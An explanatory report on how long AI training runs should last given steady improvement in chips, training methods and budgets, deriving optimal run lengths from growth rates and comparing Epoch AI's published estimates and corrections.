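# How long an AI training run should last when hardware and algorithms keep improving

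## What improves between one training run and the next

In a training run, a developer produces an AI model by having a cluster of chips work through a large body of data for weeks or months, adjusting the model as it goes. A longer run performs more computation, which generally makes the model more capable. But chips and training methods improve every year, and a run gets little benefit from improvements that arrive after it starts. A developer who waits can begin with better chips and methods, but will have less time to use them before any given date. In *The longest training run*, a report from the research organisation Epoch AI, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) quantified this trade-off and concluded that very long runs are a mistake, because runs that start later will overtake them.

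### Inside a training run

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. During training, chips run the function on a stretch of text, compare its prediction for each next token (a word or piece of a word) with the actual one, and adjust the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. For a large model, this continues for trillions of tokens. The training recipe consists of the function's design, the data and the training methods. Developers settle most of it before the run begins, and Sevilla and colleagues treat it as "more or less fixed" from then on.

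This stage, pretraining, produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but not yet much use as an assistant. Post-training is what the developer does to the base model next. Its main technique is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that models learn this way to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful and honest assistants. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), improvements in capability increasingly come from post-training, although extra computing power in pretraining still helps. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training computation than the earlier GPT-4.5 because OpenAI put its effort into post-training a smaller model (Epoch AI, *AI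 software progress*).

A developer can apply a new post-training method to an existing base model, but a new pretraining method mostly helps the next base model. Pretraining runs are therefore at greater risk of being overtaken, and pretraining has recently been improving faster. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the error of OpenAI's successive base models in predicting text they have not seen has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

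### Counting the computation

The unit of computation is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication of two numbers of the kind computers use for decimals. FLOP measures an amount of work. FLOP per second, written FLOP/s, measures a speed, and the two differ as kilometres differ from kilometres per hour. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* gives the formula that connects them:

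training compute = number of chips × run length × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the advertised speed that chips achieve in practice. They fall short mostly because they have to wait for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation* puts typical utilisation in large runs at 30 to 50 percent and, as an example, calculates the compute used to train OpenAI's image model ImageGPT. Training took roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100, which has a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s. With an assumed utilisation of 30 percent and 86,400 seconds in a day, the total is 2,500 × 125 trillion × 0.3 × 86,400, or about 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

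The sizes of a model and its training data are enough to estimate the computation needed to train it, without any information about the hardware. Passing one token through a language model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of six operations per parameter per token. Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens of text therefore takes 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion, or about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. The European Commission gives this figure for such a model in its guidelines on AI regulation, which PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes.

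Another of the Commission's examples is a model that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, for 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. That training run would take a little over 15 days on 1,000 chips, or about five months on 100. Cluster size and run length are interchangeable in the formula. A developer who wants more computation can buy faster chips, buy more of them, or run them longer.

Developers of the largest models have done all three. In figures that start in 2018, Epoch AI found that the speed of the hardware rose 1.41x a year, the number of chips 1.69x and the length of runs 1.53x, while total training compute grew about 4.2x a year. (The three trends multiply to somewhat less than the total because Epoch lacks some of the figures for some models.)

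### Price-performance, algorithmic progress and effective compute

Price-performance is how much computation per second a dollar of hardware buys. It differs from chip speed because a chip that is twice as fast but costs twice as much has the same price-performance.

Sevilla and colleagues start from a price-performance of 6.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar in 2022, so a million dollars buys 6.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Thirty days at full speed would yield about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, and sixty days would yield twice as much.

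Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a given capability, through better methods or data rather than better hardware. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of the move from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer, which underlies today's language models. It also argues that "algorithmic" may be the wrong word, since most of the gain might come from better data.

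*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a gain from better algorithms either as less computation for the same capability or as more capability from the same computation. Comparing a run that starts now with one that starts later requires the first measure, because it puts better methods and extra chips on a common scale. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in a December 2026 post that much of the recent jump in AI capability came from better algorithms, with models reaching higher levels on the same computation or less. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reported on the post in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026).

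Effective compute is the computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the methods used. If new methods need only a third as much computation to reach the same performance, ten units of computation count as thirty units of effective compute. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) defines it equivalently as the raw computation a developer would have needed to get the same performance without the new methods.

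In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson (2026) uses invented numbers to show how a company could measure this. The company trains a model in 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP and a better one in 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. From how its 2025 methods improved with scale, it works out that they would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model. The new methods are therefore about 3.3 times as efficient. Multiplied by the threefold increase in computation, this gives a tenfold increase in effective compute.

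Suppose, though, that the company uses its 2026 methods at the 2025 scale of 10²⁵ FLOP, and that the old methods would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the resulting smaller model. The efficiency gain is then only 2.5x. Some methods improve efficiency more in larger runs, so any single figure for the gain is an approximation. It is good enough for a first look at run length, but the choice of figure will matter later.

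### Converting a yearly factor into a growth rate

Some sources give progress as a yearly factor ("3x a year") and others as a doubling time. The run-length calculation uses the continuous growth rate g. In t years, a quantity growing at rate g multiplies by e^(gt), where e is about 2.718. If it triples in one year, e^g = 3, so g is the natural logarithm of 3, or 1.10. The doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by g, which is 0.693 / 1.10 = 0.63 years, or 7.6 months.

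| Yearly factor | Growth rate g | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 0.41 | 20.5 months |
| 2x | 0.69 | 12 months |
| 3x | 1.10 | 7.6 months |
| 6x | 1.79 | 4.6 months |
| 10x | 2.30 | 3.6 months |

A doubling time can also be converted to a growth rate. Sevilla and colleagues used a doubling time of 2.46 years for the price-performance of chips. Dividing 0.693 by 2.46 gives g = 0.28, so price-performance improves by a factor of about 1.33 each year.

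Growth rates are convenient because they add. If methods improve 3x a year and hardware 2x, together they improve 6x a year, and their growth rates, the natural logarithms of these factors, add up to 1.10 + 0.69 = 1.79. The yearly factors are less intuitive, particularly over part of a year. At 3x a year, six months of progress gives an improvement of the square root of 3, or 1.73x, rather than half the yearly gain.

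### A race between two runs

In an example made up for this report, suppose two developers have identical clusters and training methods become three times as efficient each year. Run A starts now and accumulates one unit of effective compute a month. Its recipe is fixed, so its rate stays the same even as methods improve elsewhere. Run B starts in month 12 with the methods available then, so it accumulates three units a month.

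| Month | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 15 | 15 | 9 |
| 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 24 | 24 | 36 |

B starts a year after A and catches up six months later. By month 24, B has done 36 units to A's 24 and has used its cluster for half as long. A's developer would have done better to leave the chips idle for a year and then start.

This is a problem if A was planned to last two years, but not if it was meant to last only a few months. If A had ended in month 12, its developer would have had a finished model on the day B began, and B would have needed until month 16 to match it.

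A rival that starts before month 12 can overtake A sooner than B does. Suppose a third run, C, starts in month 6 on the same hardware. Its methods are only 1.73 times as efficient as A's, but it has less progress to catch up on, and it draws level with A shortly after month 14. If A lasted 15 months, it would finish well ahead of B but behind C. Checking a planned run against one possible rival is therefore not enough. The maximum length of a run that no later start can overtake before it ends depends only on the growth rate g.

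Forecasts of AI progress depend on the length of training runs more than they may appear to. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a tool for estimating when AI might transform the economy, combines investment with price-performance to get the "physical FLOP" available in a given year, then adjusts for algorithmic progress to get effective FLOP. But spending on chips determines only the FLOP per second, and the total also depends on how long developers run them. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, and expects that overall growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. Developers could make up the difference with more chips, by building clusters faster or by spreading a run across several clusters.

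## Calculating the optimal length from a single rate of progress

A developer might want to reach a certain level of capability as soon as possible, to have the strongest possible model by a certain date, or to have a good model available at all times. If technology improves at a steady growth rate g, the optimal run length is 1/g for the first two goals and two thirds of that for the third.

### Finishing a fixed job soonest

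Astronomers solved this problem for their own computers in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999). The paper describes a researcher with a fixed budget and a long calculation to run. The computing power that the budget buys doubles every 18 months, so the researcher can either buy a computer and start today, or wait and buy a faster one.

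Suppose the calculation would take N months on today's computer. A computer bought after a wait of s months is 2^(s/18) times as fast, so:

finishing time = s + N × 2^(−s/18)

The paper's example is a job that would take 41.2 months on today's computer.

| Wait (months) | Computing time (months) | Finished in month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.2 | 41.2 |
| 6 | 32.7 | 38.7 |
| 12 | 26.0 | 38.0 |
| 18 | 20.6 | 38.6 |
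| 24 | 16.4 | 40.4 |
| 30 | 13.0 | 43.0 |

A researcher who waits a year before starting gets the result 3.25 months sooner than one who starts at once, but a researcher who waits two and a half years gets it later.

Setting the derivative of the finishing time to zero gives the best wait for any other job. With g = 0.693/18 per month, the derivative is 1 − g × N × e^(−gs), which is zero when N × e^(−gs) = 1/g, or 26 months. N × e^(−gs) is the time the job will take on the computer bought after the wait, so the researcher should start once that time has fallen to 26 months. The size of the job affects only the length of the wait. For a job that would take 100 months today, the best wait is 35 months, and the job finishes after 26 months of computing, in month 61.

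If a job already takes less than 26 months, waiting only delays it. Gottbrath and colleagues note that such jobs finish in the order people start them.

The result applies to a training run if "job" means a target level of effective compute. When methods become three times as efficient each year, g is 1.10 per year and 1/g is 10.9 months. If a model would take 24 months to train with today's methods, the best time to start is 8.6 months from now. Training then takes 10.9 months, so the model is ready after 19.5 months.

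### The same problem with starships

Interstellar travel poses a version of this problem in which the job is a distance and the ship's speed improves over time. Millis (2010), in *Energy, Incessant Obsolescence, and the First Interstellar Missions*, describes the worry that a faster ship launched later will pass any ship launched now, which discourages people from launching at all. But Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, found that under steady growth, travellers who leave at one particular time arrive before those who leave earlier or later. Kennedy called the search for that time the wait calculation.

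Kennedy's example is a trip to Barnard's Star, six light years away. It would take 12,000 years at 150 kilometres per second, about ten times the speed of the New Horizons probe, according to the space-travel website Centauri Dreams. Kennedy supposed that the achievable speed doubles every 100 years. Then 1/g is 100/0.693, or 144 years, and the formula for the astronomers' computers gives a wait of 638 years followed by a journey of 144 years. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes Kennedy's own answer, a wait of about 635 years and a journey of 145.

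However, Kennedy gives the growth rate in that passage as "about 1.4% per annum", which seems to be twice the correct figure. A speed that doubles every century grows by only 0.7 percent a year. If speed grew by 1.4 percent a year, the best journey would last 72 years. The 1.4 percent probably refers to growth in the economy or in its energy supply. A ship's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so a civilisation that doubles its energy every 50 years doubles its speed only every 100 years.

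The g in 1/g is therefore the growth rate of whatever does the work, which may differ from the growth rate of the resources behind it. For AI, g is the rate at which training becomes more efficient, and research spending may grow much faster or more slowly.

The length of the best journey does not depend on the destination. In the blog post *Q*, Appell (2020) applied the same doubling time to Proxima Centauri, starting from a trip that would take 53,000 years at present speeds. The best plan is to wait 852 years and then travel for 144. Just over two years into its journey, the new ship would pass one launched today.

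The growth rate, by contrast, matters a great deal. Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, estimated it from the record speeds of vehicles over 211 years, from a steam locomotive at about one metre per second in 1804 to the Voyager 1 probe at 17,000 metres per second. Speeds grew by 4.72 percent a year, doubling every 15 years, so 1/g is 21.7 years. For a star that would take 100 years to reach at today's speed, the best plan is to wait 33.1 years and arrive 54.8 years from now. If a star is already within 21.7 years' travel, waiting cannot make the arrival earlier.

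Kennedy and Heller use the same formula, but Kennedy recommends a journey of 144 years and Heller one of 22 years. The difference comes entirely from the growth rates they use. Heller warns that small changes in such rates have "dramatic effects" on the predictions. Applying the formula to AI has the same problem, since estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress vary widely.

### Doing the most work by a deadline

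Sevilla and colleagues start from a different goal. Their developer has a fixed sum of money and a deadline T, and wants to do as much computation as possible before then. The developer buys hardware at time S and runs it until the deadline. If H(S) is the price-performance available at time S, each dollar yields:

computation per dollar = H(S) × (T − S)

A later start raises H(S) but shortens the run, whose length is T − S. Since H grows at rate g, the derivative of the product H(S) × (T − S) with respect to S is H(S) × [g(T − S) − 1]. It is zero when the length of the run equals 1/g.

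Delaying a run by a day gives it better technology but less time before the deadline. At 3x a year, technology improves by about 0.30 percent a day. A run with 365 days left would lose 1/365 of its time, or 0.27 percent, by starting a day later, so the delay is worthwhile. With 200 days left, it would lose 0.5 percent, which is more than it gains. The gain and loss are equal with 332 days left, or 10.9 months. If the deadline is closer than that, the developer should start immediately.

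In the scenario where only the price-performance of hardware improves, Sevilla and colleagues use g = 0.28 and get an optimal run of 3.6 years. All their scenarios that add better algorithms give shorter runs, as do most that add growing budgets.

This goal has the same answer as finishing a fixed job soonest. Suppose a developer has found the start date that completes a certain amount of work soonest, and that the run ends on 1 June. A run with any other start date could not do more work by 1 June, because it would then have completed the original amount before that date.

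Hardware improves in generations rather than a little every day. Sevilla and colleagues expect this to sometimes shift the optimal length by a few months, such as when a developer waits for a new chip, but not to change the main conclusion.

Renting is a bigger complication because a developer who rents chips pays for each hour of use, while one who buys them gets more computation out of them by using them for longer. Renting twice as many chips for half as long costs about the same, and rental prices fall over time. So as long as the run needs only a small part of the capacity on the market, the cheapest plan is to wait until just before the deadline and rent a very large number of chips for a short time. Sevilla and colleagues accept that their model does not apply to such runs. It is meant for the largest runs, for which a developer cannot simply double the number of chips.

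### Keeping the best model over time

A company that sells access to its models may have no single date in mind, because it always needs a good model and replaces each one when the next is ready. The following derivation, which is this report's own, assumes that the company trains one model after another on a single cluster, each for a time L and with the best methods available when its run starts. Since the cluster stays the same, g includes only progress in methods.

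When a run finishes, the model's training recipe is already L old. The company uses this model until the next run finishes, when the recipe is 2L old. The recipe of the model in use is therefore 1.5L old on average.

At the average age of its methods, the model's effective compute is proportional to L × e^(−1.5gL). A longer run raises the first factor, because the cluster does more computation for each model, but lowers the second, because the methods are older. If every doubling of effective compute counts as an equal improvement, the company should maximise the average logarithm, ln L − 1.5gL. Its derivative, 1/L − 1.5g, is zero at the optimal length, L = 2/(3g).

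At 3x a year, this gives runs of 7.3 months, compared with 10.9 months for a single deadline. The runs are shorter because a long run delays the next model as well as the one being trained. With 10.9-month runs, the company's models would have about 9 percent less effective compute on average, which is equivalent to being a month behind.

The optimal length changes little if the company averages effective compute itself instead of its logarithm, after removing the general upward trend. It is then 0.693/g, exactly one doubling time, or 7.6 months when progress is 3x a year.

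Fixed delays do not change the optimal length when the company counts doublings equally. If it tests each model for two months before release, or leaves the cluster idle for two weeks between runs, its models are older by an amount that does not depend on L, so the derivative stays the same. However, the derivation assumes that every run starts from nothing, so a company that can carry progress over from one model to the next faces a different choice.

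### When a later run catches up

The optimum for a single run is also a limit on how long a run can last without being vulnerable to a later one. Run A in the earlier race did one unit of effective compute a month. Suppose a rival with the same budget starts d months after it, with technology that is e^(gd) times as good. The rival has caught up at time t if its shorter but faster run has done the same amount of work:

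t = e^(gd) × (t − d)

Solving for t gives:

t = d / (1 − e^(−gd))

Gottbrath and colleagues have the same formula in another form, as the size of job for which a given wait makes no difference to the finishing time. With methods that improve 3x a year, it gives these dates:

| Rival starts in month | Rival catches up in month |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11.4 |
| 3 | 12.5 |
| 6 | 14.2 |
| 12 | 18.0 |
| 24 | 27.0 |

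The sooner the rival starts, the sooner it catches up, but t always exceeds 1/g, here 10.9 months, because 1 − e^(−gd) is always smaller than gd. As d shrinks towards zero, t approaches 1/g. A rival that starts only a day after A has slightly better technology, and needs almost 11 months for that to make up for the lost day.

This makes 1/g the overtaking limit. If a run lasts longer than 1/g, some run started later on the same budget will be ahead of it by the time it finishes, but no later run can match a shorter one before it ends.

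However, the lead may be very small. If A lasts 12 months, about a month over the limit, the strongest possible rival starts 1.1 months after A and has done only 0.5 percent more by the end. A developer who exceeds the limit could have chosen a better plan, but may have lost very little by not doing so.

### How much the exact length matters

How much a developer loses by choosing the wrong length follows from comparing two runs that end on the same date. A run of length L achieves effective compute proportional to L × e^(−gL). For the optimal run, with L = 1/g, this is (1/g) × e^(−1). Dividing the first by the second gives the share of the best possible result that the developer keeps:

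share = gL × e^(1 − gL)

| Run length compared with 1/g | Length at 3x a year | Share of the best result |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 2.7 months | 53% |
| Half | 5.5 months | 82% |
| Two thirds | 7.3 months | 93% |
| Equal | 10.9 months | 100% |
| One and a half times | 16.4 months | 91% |
| Double | 21.8 months | 74% |
| Triple | 32.8 months | 41% |

Effective compute changes little when the length of a run is near the optimum. A run between two thirds and one and a half times the optimal length achieves more than 90 percent of the maximum effective compute. In the example of two developers with identical clusters, the run that started in month 12 had done 36 units of effective compute by month 24. Starting about a month later, at the best possible date, would have given 36.2 units.

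A run of half the optimal length achieves 82 percent of the result. At 3x a year, the missing 18 percent equals about two months of progress, and the shorter run frees the cluster for an extra five and a half months. The formula for a single deadline does not include the value of that time. A company that already owns its cluster could use it to train another model, run experiments or serve customers, so it has a reason to choose a run well below 1/g. It has no such reason to go above 1/g, since a longer run uses more cluster time and achieves less by the same date.

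The same ratio gives how much is lost by misjudging the growth rate, g. A developer who thinks methods improve half as fast as they do will plan a run twice as long as the optimum and get 74 percent of what the optimal run would achieve. One who thinks they improve twice as fast as they do will plan a run half as long as the optimum and get 82 percent. An estimate of g that is wrong by a factor of two is therefore tolerable for planning a single run.

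Sevilla and colleagues argue that uncertainty about future progress should push developers towards shorter runs. They borrow the idea from portfolio theory, where an investor who is unsure about the future avoids locking up money in long projects. Whether the formula supports this depends on how the developer values a better model. Suppose the deadline is two years away, the developer has to fix the start date now, and methods are equally likely to improve 1.5x or 6x a year. On a logarithmic scale the two possibilities average out to 3x a year, so a developer who counts every doubling equally should still plan for 10.9 months. But a developer who wants the highest average effective compute should plan for only 7.4 months, because waiting gains so much if progress turns out to be fast. (These figures are this report's own.)

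### Developers without a deadline

One objection to the deadline calculation is that most developers do not have a deadline. Sevilla and colleagues raise this objection, noting that researchers are often happy to wait longer for results. If a developer is willing to wait indefinitely, no run length gives the most computation, because running for another month always adds more.

They reply that competition has the same effect as a deadline. Many labs start training runs at different times. Among the models released in any given quarter, the one trained with the most computation will come from the lab whose run was closest to the optimal length. Labs whose runs are much shorter or longer will fall behind, whether or not anyone has done the calculation.

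This reply depends on labs having similar budgets, and it is weaker because a lab loses fairly little by missing the optimal length. A lab that trains for twice the optimal length can make up the loss with 36 percent more hardware, and one that trains for half the optimal length needs 21 percent more. When some labs can spend several times as much as others, the lab with the most computation in a given quarter may just be the richest. Competition would discourage runs of four or five times the optimal length, but it would do little to make labs shorten their runs from 16 months to 11. Sevilla and colleagues also assume that the models with the most computation will be the most impressive, which is less certain when some labs have better methods than others.

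The objection has a better answer when a run is too long. Every run ends on some date, even if nobody chose it in advance, and that date can serve as the deadline. If the run lasted longer than 1/g, the developer could have had a better model on the same day by starting later. This is true even for a developer with no competitors and no hurry, provided it could have kept its money or cluster until the later start.

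Without a deadline, 1/g is the longest run worth planning, but the argument does not rule out shorter runs. A run half that long would have achieved more by its finishing date if it had started earlier, but the developer cannot go back and do that. Gottbrath and colleagues make the same point about small calculations, which "should have been started in the past", and decline to consider what they call "anti-slack". The developer could let the run continue, but would then get the model later. A developer who needs a model now may therefore have good reason to stop well before 1/g.

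## Choosing which kinds of progress to count

The growth rate g in the run-length formula is the sum of the rates at which things improve while a developer waits. Chips and training methods get better, and the developer's budget may grow too. Sevilla and colleagues calculated the optimal run length for several combinations of these three and got answers from 6.5 months to 3.6 years. The right combination depends on what the developer would gain by starting later.

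### Hardware, algorithms and budgets

Sevilla and colleagues used these growth rates in 2022:

| What improves | Growth rate | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| Price-performance of hardware | 0.281 | 1.33x |
| Algorithms | 0.541 | 1.72x |
| Budgets | 1.03 | 2.8x |

The rate for algorithms comes from a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the computation needed for a given result had fallen 44-fold in seven years. Dividing the natural logarithm of 44 by seven gives a rate of 0.541 per year. The study used data from computer vision rather than language models, and Sevilla and colleagues call this rate the biggest uncertainty in their calculation. They already suspected that some algorithms were improving faster.

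They got the budget rate by subtraction. The computation used in large training runs was doubling every 6.3 months, a growth rate of about 1.31. Subtracting 0.281 for better hardware leaves 1.03 for higher spending. At least one company's budget is still growing at about this pace. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 spending, although that pays for much more than training runs.

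Adding up the rates and taking 1/g gives four scenarios:

| What the developer gains by waiting | g | Optimal run |
|---|---|---|
| Better hardware | 0.281 | 3.6 years |
| Better hardware and algorithms | 0.822 | 1.2 years |
| Better hardware and a bigger budget | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| All three | 1.85 | 6.5 months |

The first scenario assumes that a developer buys chips once, with a fixed budget, and that training methods have stopped improving. The optimal training run then lasts 3.6 years, a figure useful mainly as an upper limit. The second scenario adds algorithmic progress, which shortens the optimum to 14.6 months. The report's main conclusion, that training runs will probably last less than 14 to 15 months, comes from this second scenario.

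Even the hardware term may overstate the gain from a short delay. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a post from a 2023 mentorship programme in which Epoch AI's researchers worked with Harvard students, points out that new chips arrive only every one to two years. Most training runs are shorter than that, so starting a run a few months later would usually mean using the same chips.

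Better chips and methods are available to everyone, but a budget belongs to one developer. The overtaking limit compares two runs on the same budget, so rising budgets do not affect it. Including them in g would instead show when a run would lose to a later one with more money behind it. A lab with flat funding may well lose to richer rivals, but it cannot prevent this by waiting, because waiting does not bring it more money. It should leave budgets out of g however fast the rest of the industry's spending rises.

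The budget rate of 1.03 is also probably too high. Training compute grew partly because runs became longer, and the subtraction counts that growth as money. Sevilla and colleagues noticed this but believed the effect was small. Epoch AI later found that training runs for the largest language models have become about 1.4x longer each year since 2020, a growth rate of 0.34. Taking that away as well leaves 0.69 for budgets, and the optimal run with all three kinds of progress becomes 7.9 months instead of 6.5. (This adjustment is this report's own.)

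### Where the figure of 2.5 months came from

The original version of the report mistakenly gave 2.5 months for the scenario with all three kinds of progress. The calculation used 3.84 as the growth rate of budgets instead of 1.03, which made g 4.66. A rate of 3.84 would mean that budgets grow about 47-fold every year.

Sevilla and colleagues corrected the answer to 6.5 months in June 2023, after a reader, Nick Gabrieli, noticed the error. They had already corrected the scenario with hardware and budgets in September 2022. But the old figure remains in the conclusion, which gives the length of optimal runs as "between 2.5 months and 3.6 years", and in the introduction, which gives "less than 3 months" for developers who cannot upgrade their hardware. The tables on the same page have the correct figure.

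A third change, in May 2026, added Sebastian DeLorenzo's scenario for developers who can add chips during a run but cannot change the training recipe. The optimal run in this scenario is 10.2 months. The conclusion does not reflect this either, and still gives 1.2 years as the shortest optimal run for developers who can upgrade their hardware.

### Buying more chips during the run

The scenarios with rising budgets assume that a run uses only the chips its developer can afford on the first day. But a developer can pause a run, save its state and resume it on a larger cluster. Sevilla and colleagues call this hardware swapping, although their calculation keeps the old chips and adds new ones.

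With a fixed budget, being able to add chips makes no difference, because the developer does best by spending all the money at once, on the date that gives the most computation per dollar. With a rising budget, the developer spends what it has when the run starts and buys more chips as money comes in.

Let I(t) be the total money available by time t, growing at rate g_I, and let H(t) be price-performance, growing at rate g_H. The run starts at S and ends at the deadline T. The first purchase buys H(S) × I(S) of computation per second, which runs for the whole time. At a later moment u, money arrives at the rate g_I × I(u), and the chips it buys run for the remaining time, T − u:

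total compute = H(S) × I(S) × (T − S) + ∫ H(u) × g_I × I(u) × (T − u) du

where the integral runs from S to T. Writing L for T − S, the derivative of the first term with respect to S is:

H(S) × I(S) × [(g_H + g_I) × L − 1]

A later start also removes the earliest of the later purchases, so the derivative of the second term is:

−H(S) × I(S) × g_I × L

Adding these cancels the terms with g_I and leaves H(S) × I(S) × (g_H × L − 1). This is zero when L = 1/g_H, or 3.6 years, the same length as with a fixed budget.

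For example, suppose a developer has $100 million today and will receive another $1 million tomorrow. If the run starts today, the developer buys $100 million of today's chips and adds $1 million of tomorrow's. If it starts tomorrow, the developer buys $101 million of tomorrow's chips. The extra million buys the same chips on the same day either way, so it is no reason to wait. The only gain from waiting is that the first $100 million buys slightly better chips.

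### When the recipe stays the same

Chips added halfway through a run still have to use the training recipe chosen at the start. Sevilla and colleagues therefore multiply the total compute by the efficiency of the methods available on the start date. That efficiency grows at rate g_S as the start date moves later.

The best start date is the one at which another day's delay gains as much as it loses. The delay loses one day of work by the initial cluster. Taking that as the unit, better chips in the first purchase gain back g_H × L, as before. Better methods gain g_S × W, where W is all the work done in the run, measured in years of work by the initial cluster. The optimum is therefore where:

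g_H × L + g_S × W = 1

Working out the integral, with g_H + g_I written as k, gives:

W = (g_H / k) × L + (g_I / k²) × (e^(kL) − 1)

Substituting this into the condition gives the same equation as in the report. It has no algebraic solution, but trying different lengths soon finds the answer. With the 2022 rates, k is 1.311:

| Run length | W (years) | Gain from better chips | Gain from better methods | Total |
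|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 9 months | 1.16 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| 10.2 months | 1.41 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| 12 months | 1.84 | 0.28 | 0.99 | 1.28 |

The developer should start later if the planned run is longer than 10.2 months, because the total then exceeds 1, and earlier if it is shorter.

If budgets did not rise, the optimal run would last 14.6 months. Rising budgets shorten it because they raise W, even though the developer can add chips at any time. In a run of 10.2 months, the growing cluster does as much work as the initial cluster would do in 1.41 years, and by the end it is 2.6 times as fast as at the start. All that work uses the recipe from the first day. Delaying the start improves the recipe for all of it, and the developer gives up only some work by the cluster at its initial, smallest size.

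This is a problem for a choice that Epoch AI made when it updated the calculation in 2025. With newer rates, it counted only hardware and algorithms and got 8.6 months. It left budgets out because developers can, with some engineering effort, add newly bought chips during a run. That reason would be enough if methods were not improving, since the budget terms would then cancel. But Epoch's own calculation includes algorithmic progress of 3x a year. Putting its 2025 rates into the equation of May 2026, with budgets still growing at 1.03, gives 6.6 months, two months less than Epoch's figure. (This comparison is this report's own.)

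The difference matters little in practice. A developer whose optimum is 6.6 months would lose only about 3 percent of effective compute by training for 8.6 months. With the 2022 rates, a developer whose optimum is 10.2 months would lose 6 percent by training for the 14.6 months from the scenario without budgets, and 8 percent by training for the 6.5 months from the scenario where it cannot add chips. Ignoring algorithmic progress is a much worse mistake. If the same developer trained for 3.6 years, it would end up with 30 percent of the effective compute it could have had by the same date.

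Adding chips is also harder in practice than in the equation. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that SpaceX ran into communication delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect its Colossus 1 data centre to its others, and ended up renting the site to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. New chips help a run already under way only if they can exchange data with the old ones quickly enough. Otherwise they can't be used until the next run, and the 6.5-month scenario is more realistic.

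### A fleet that grows anyway

In the chip-adding scenarios, the developer keeps its money until the run starts. A large lab is more likely to buy chips continuously, because it also needs them for experiments and for serving customers. The date of any one training run then doesn't affect which chips the lab owns. The following derivation for such a lab is original to this report.

Suppose the computing power of the fleet grows at rate g_F, and that every new chip can join the run. Delaying the start by a day loses a day of work by the fleet as it is on the start date. In return, it improves the methods used in the rest of the run. The fleet's total work during the run, measured in years of work by the fleet as it was at the start, is (e^(g_F × L) − 1) / g_F. Setting g_S times this equal to 1 and solving for L gives:

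L = ln(1 + g_F / g_S) / g_F

With g_F = 1.31 for hardware and budgets together, and g_S = 0.541 for algorithms, the optimal run lasts 11.3 months. The first month contributes 4.8 percent of the run's total work, while waiting a month would improve the algorithms by 4.6 percent, so starting slightly earlier or later would gain almost nothing. If the fleet did not grow, the first month would contribute almost 9 percent of the work in a run of this length, and the lab would do better to start much earlier.

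Hardware progress affects this lab only by making its fleet of chips grow faster. If methods stopped improving, the lab would have no reason to delay a run, since its chips would sit idle while it waited.

### Renting chips or selling them afterwards

Sevilla and colleagues count the full price of the chips as a cost of a single run, as if the chips became worthless at the deadline. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* objects that a company can keep using its chips after the run, or rent them out. Buying chips shortly before a deadline therefore wastes much less money than their calculation implies.

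Old chips have recently held their value well. On Nvidia's results call in November 2026, its finance chief, Colette Kress, said customers were renewing long leases on Hopper-generation chips, which include the H100, at up to twice the original price. Nvidia was by then shipping its newest generation in volume, according to 东方财富网's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026).

Suppose chips lose a quarter of their value each year. If a developer buys a $100 million cluster, trains for a year and then sells the chips, the run costs $25 million in lost value. A cluster twice as large, sold after six months, loses about $27 million. The two runs do the same amount of computation for almost the same cost, but the shorter one can start six months later and use better methods.

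In effect, the developer pays by the chip-hour, as a renter does. Taken literally, this means the developer should also wait until the last moment and then train on an enormous number of chips, which *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* calls "practically impossible".

One obstacle is that a training run cannot make good use of unlimited chips. At each step, the chips compute adjustments to the model from a batch of text and average them. More chips can process a larger batch in the same time, which makes the average more accurate. But above a certain size, called the critical batch size, the extra accuracy helps very little. *Pretraining LLMs* (2026), Argonne National Laboratory's course for supercomputer users, includes critical batch size among the issues in training on an entire machine.

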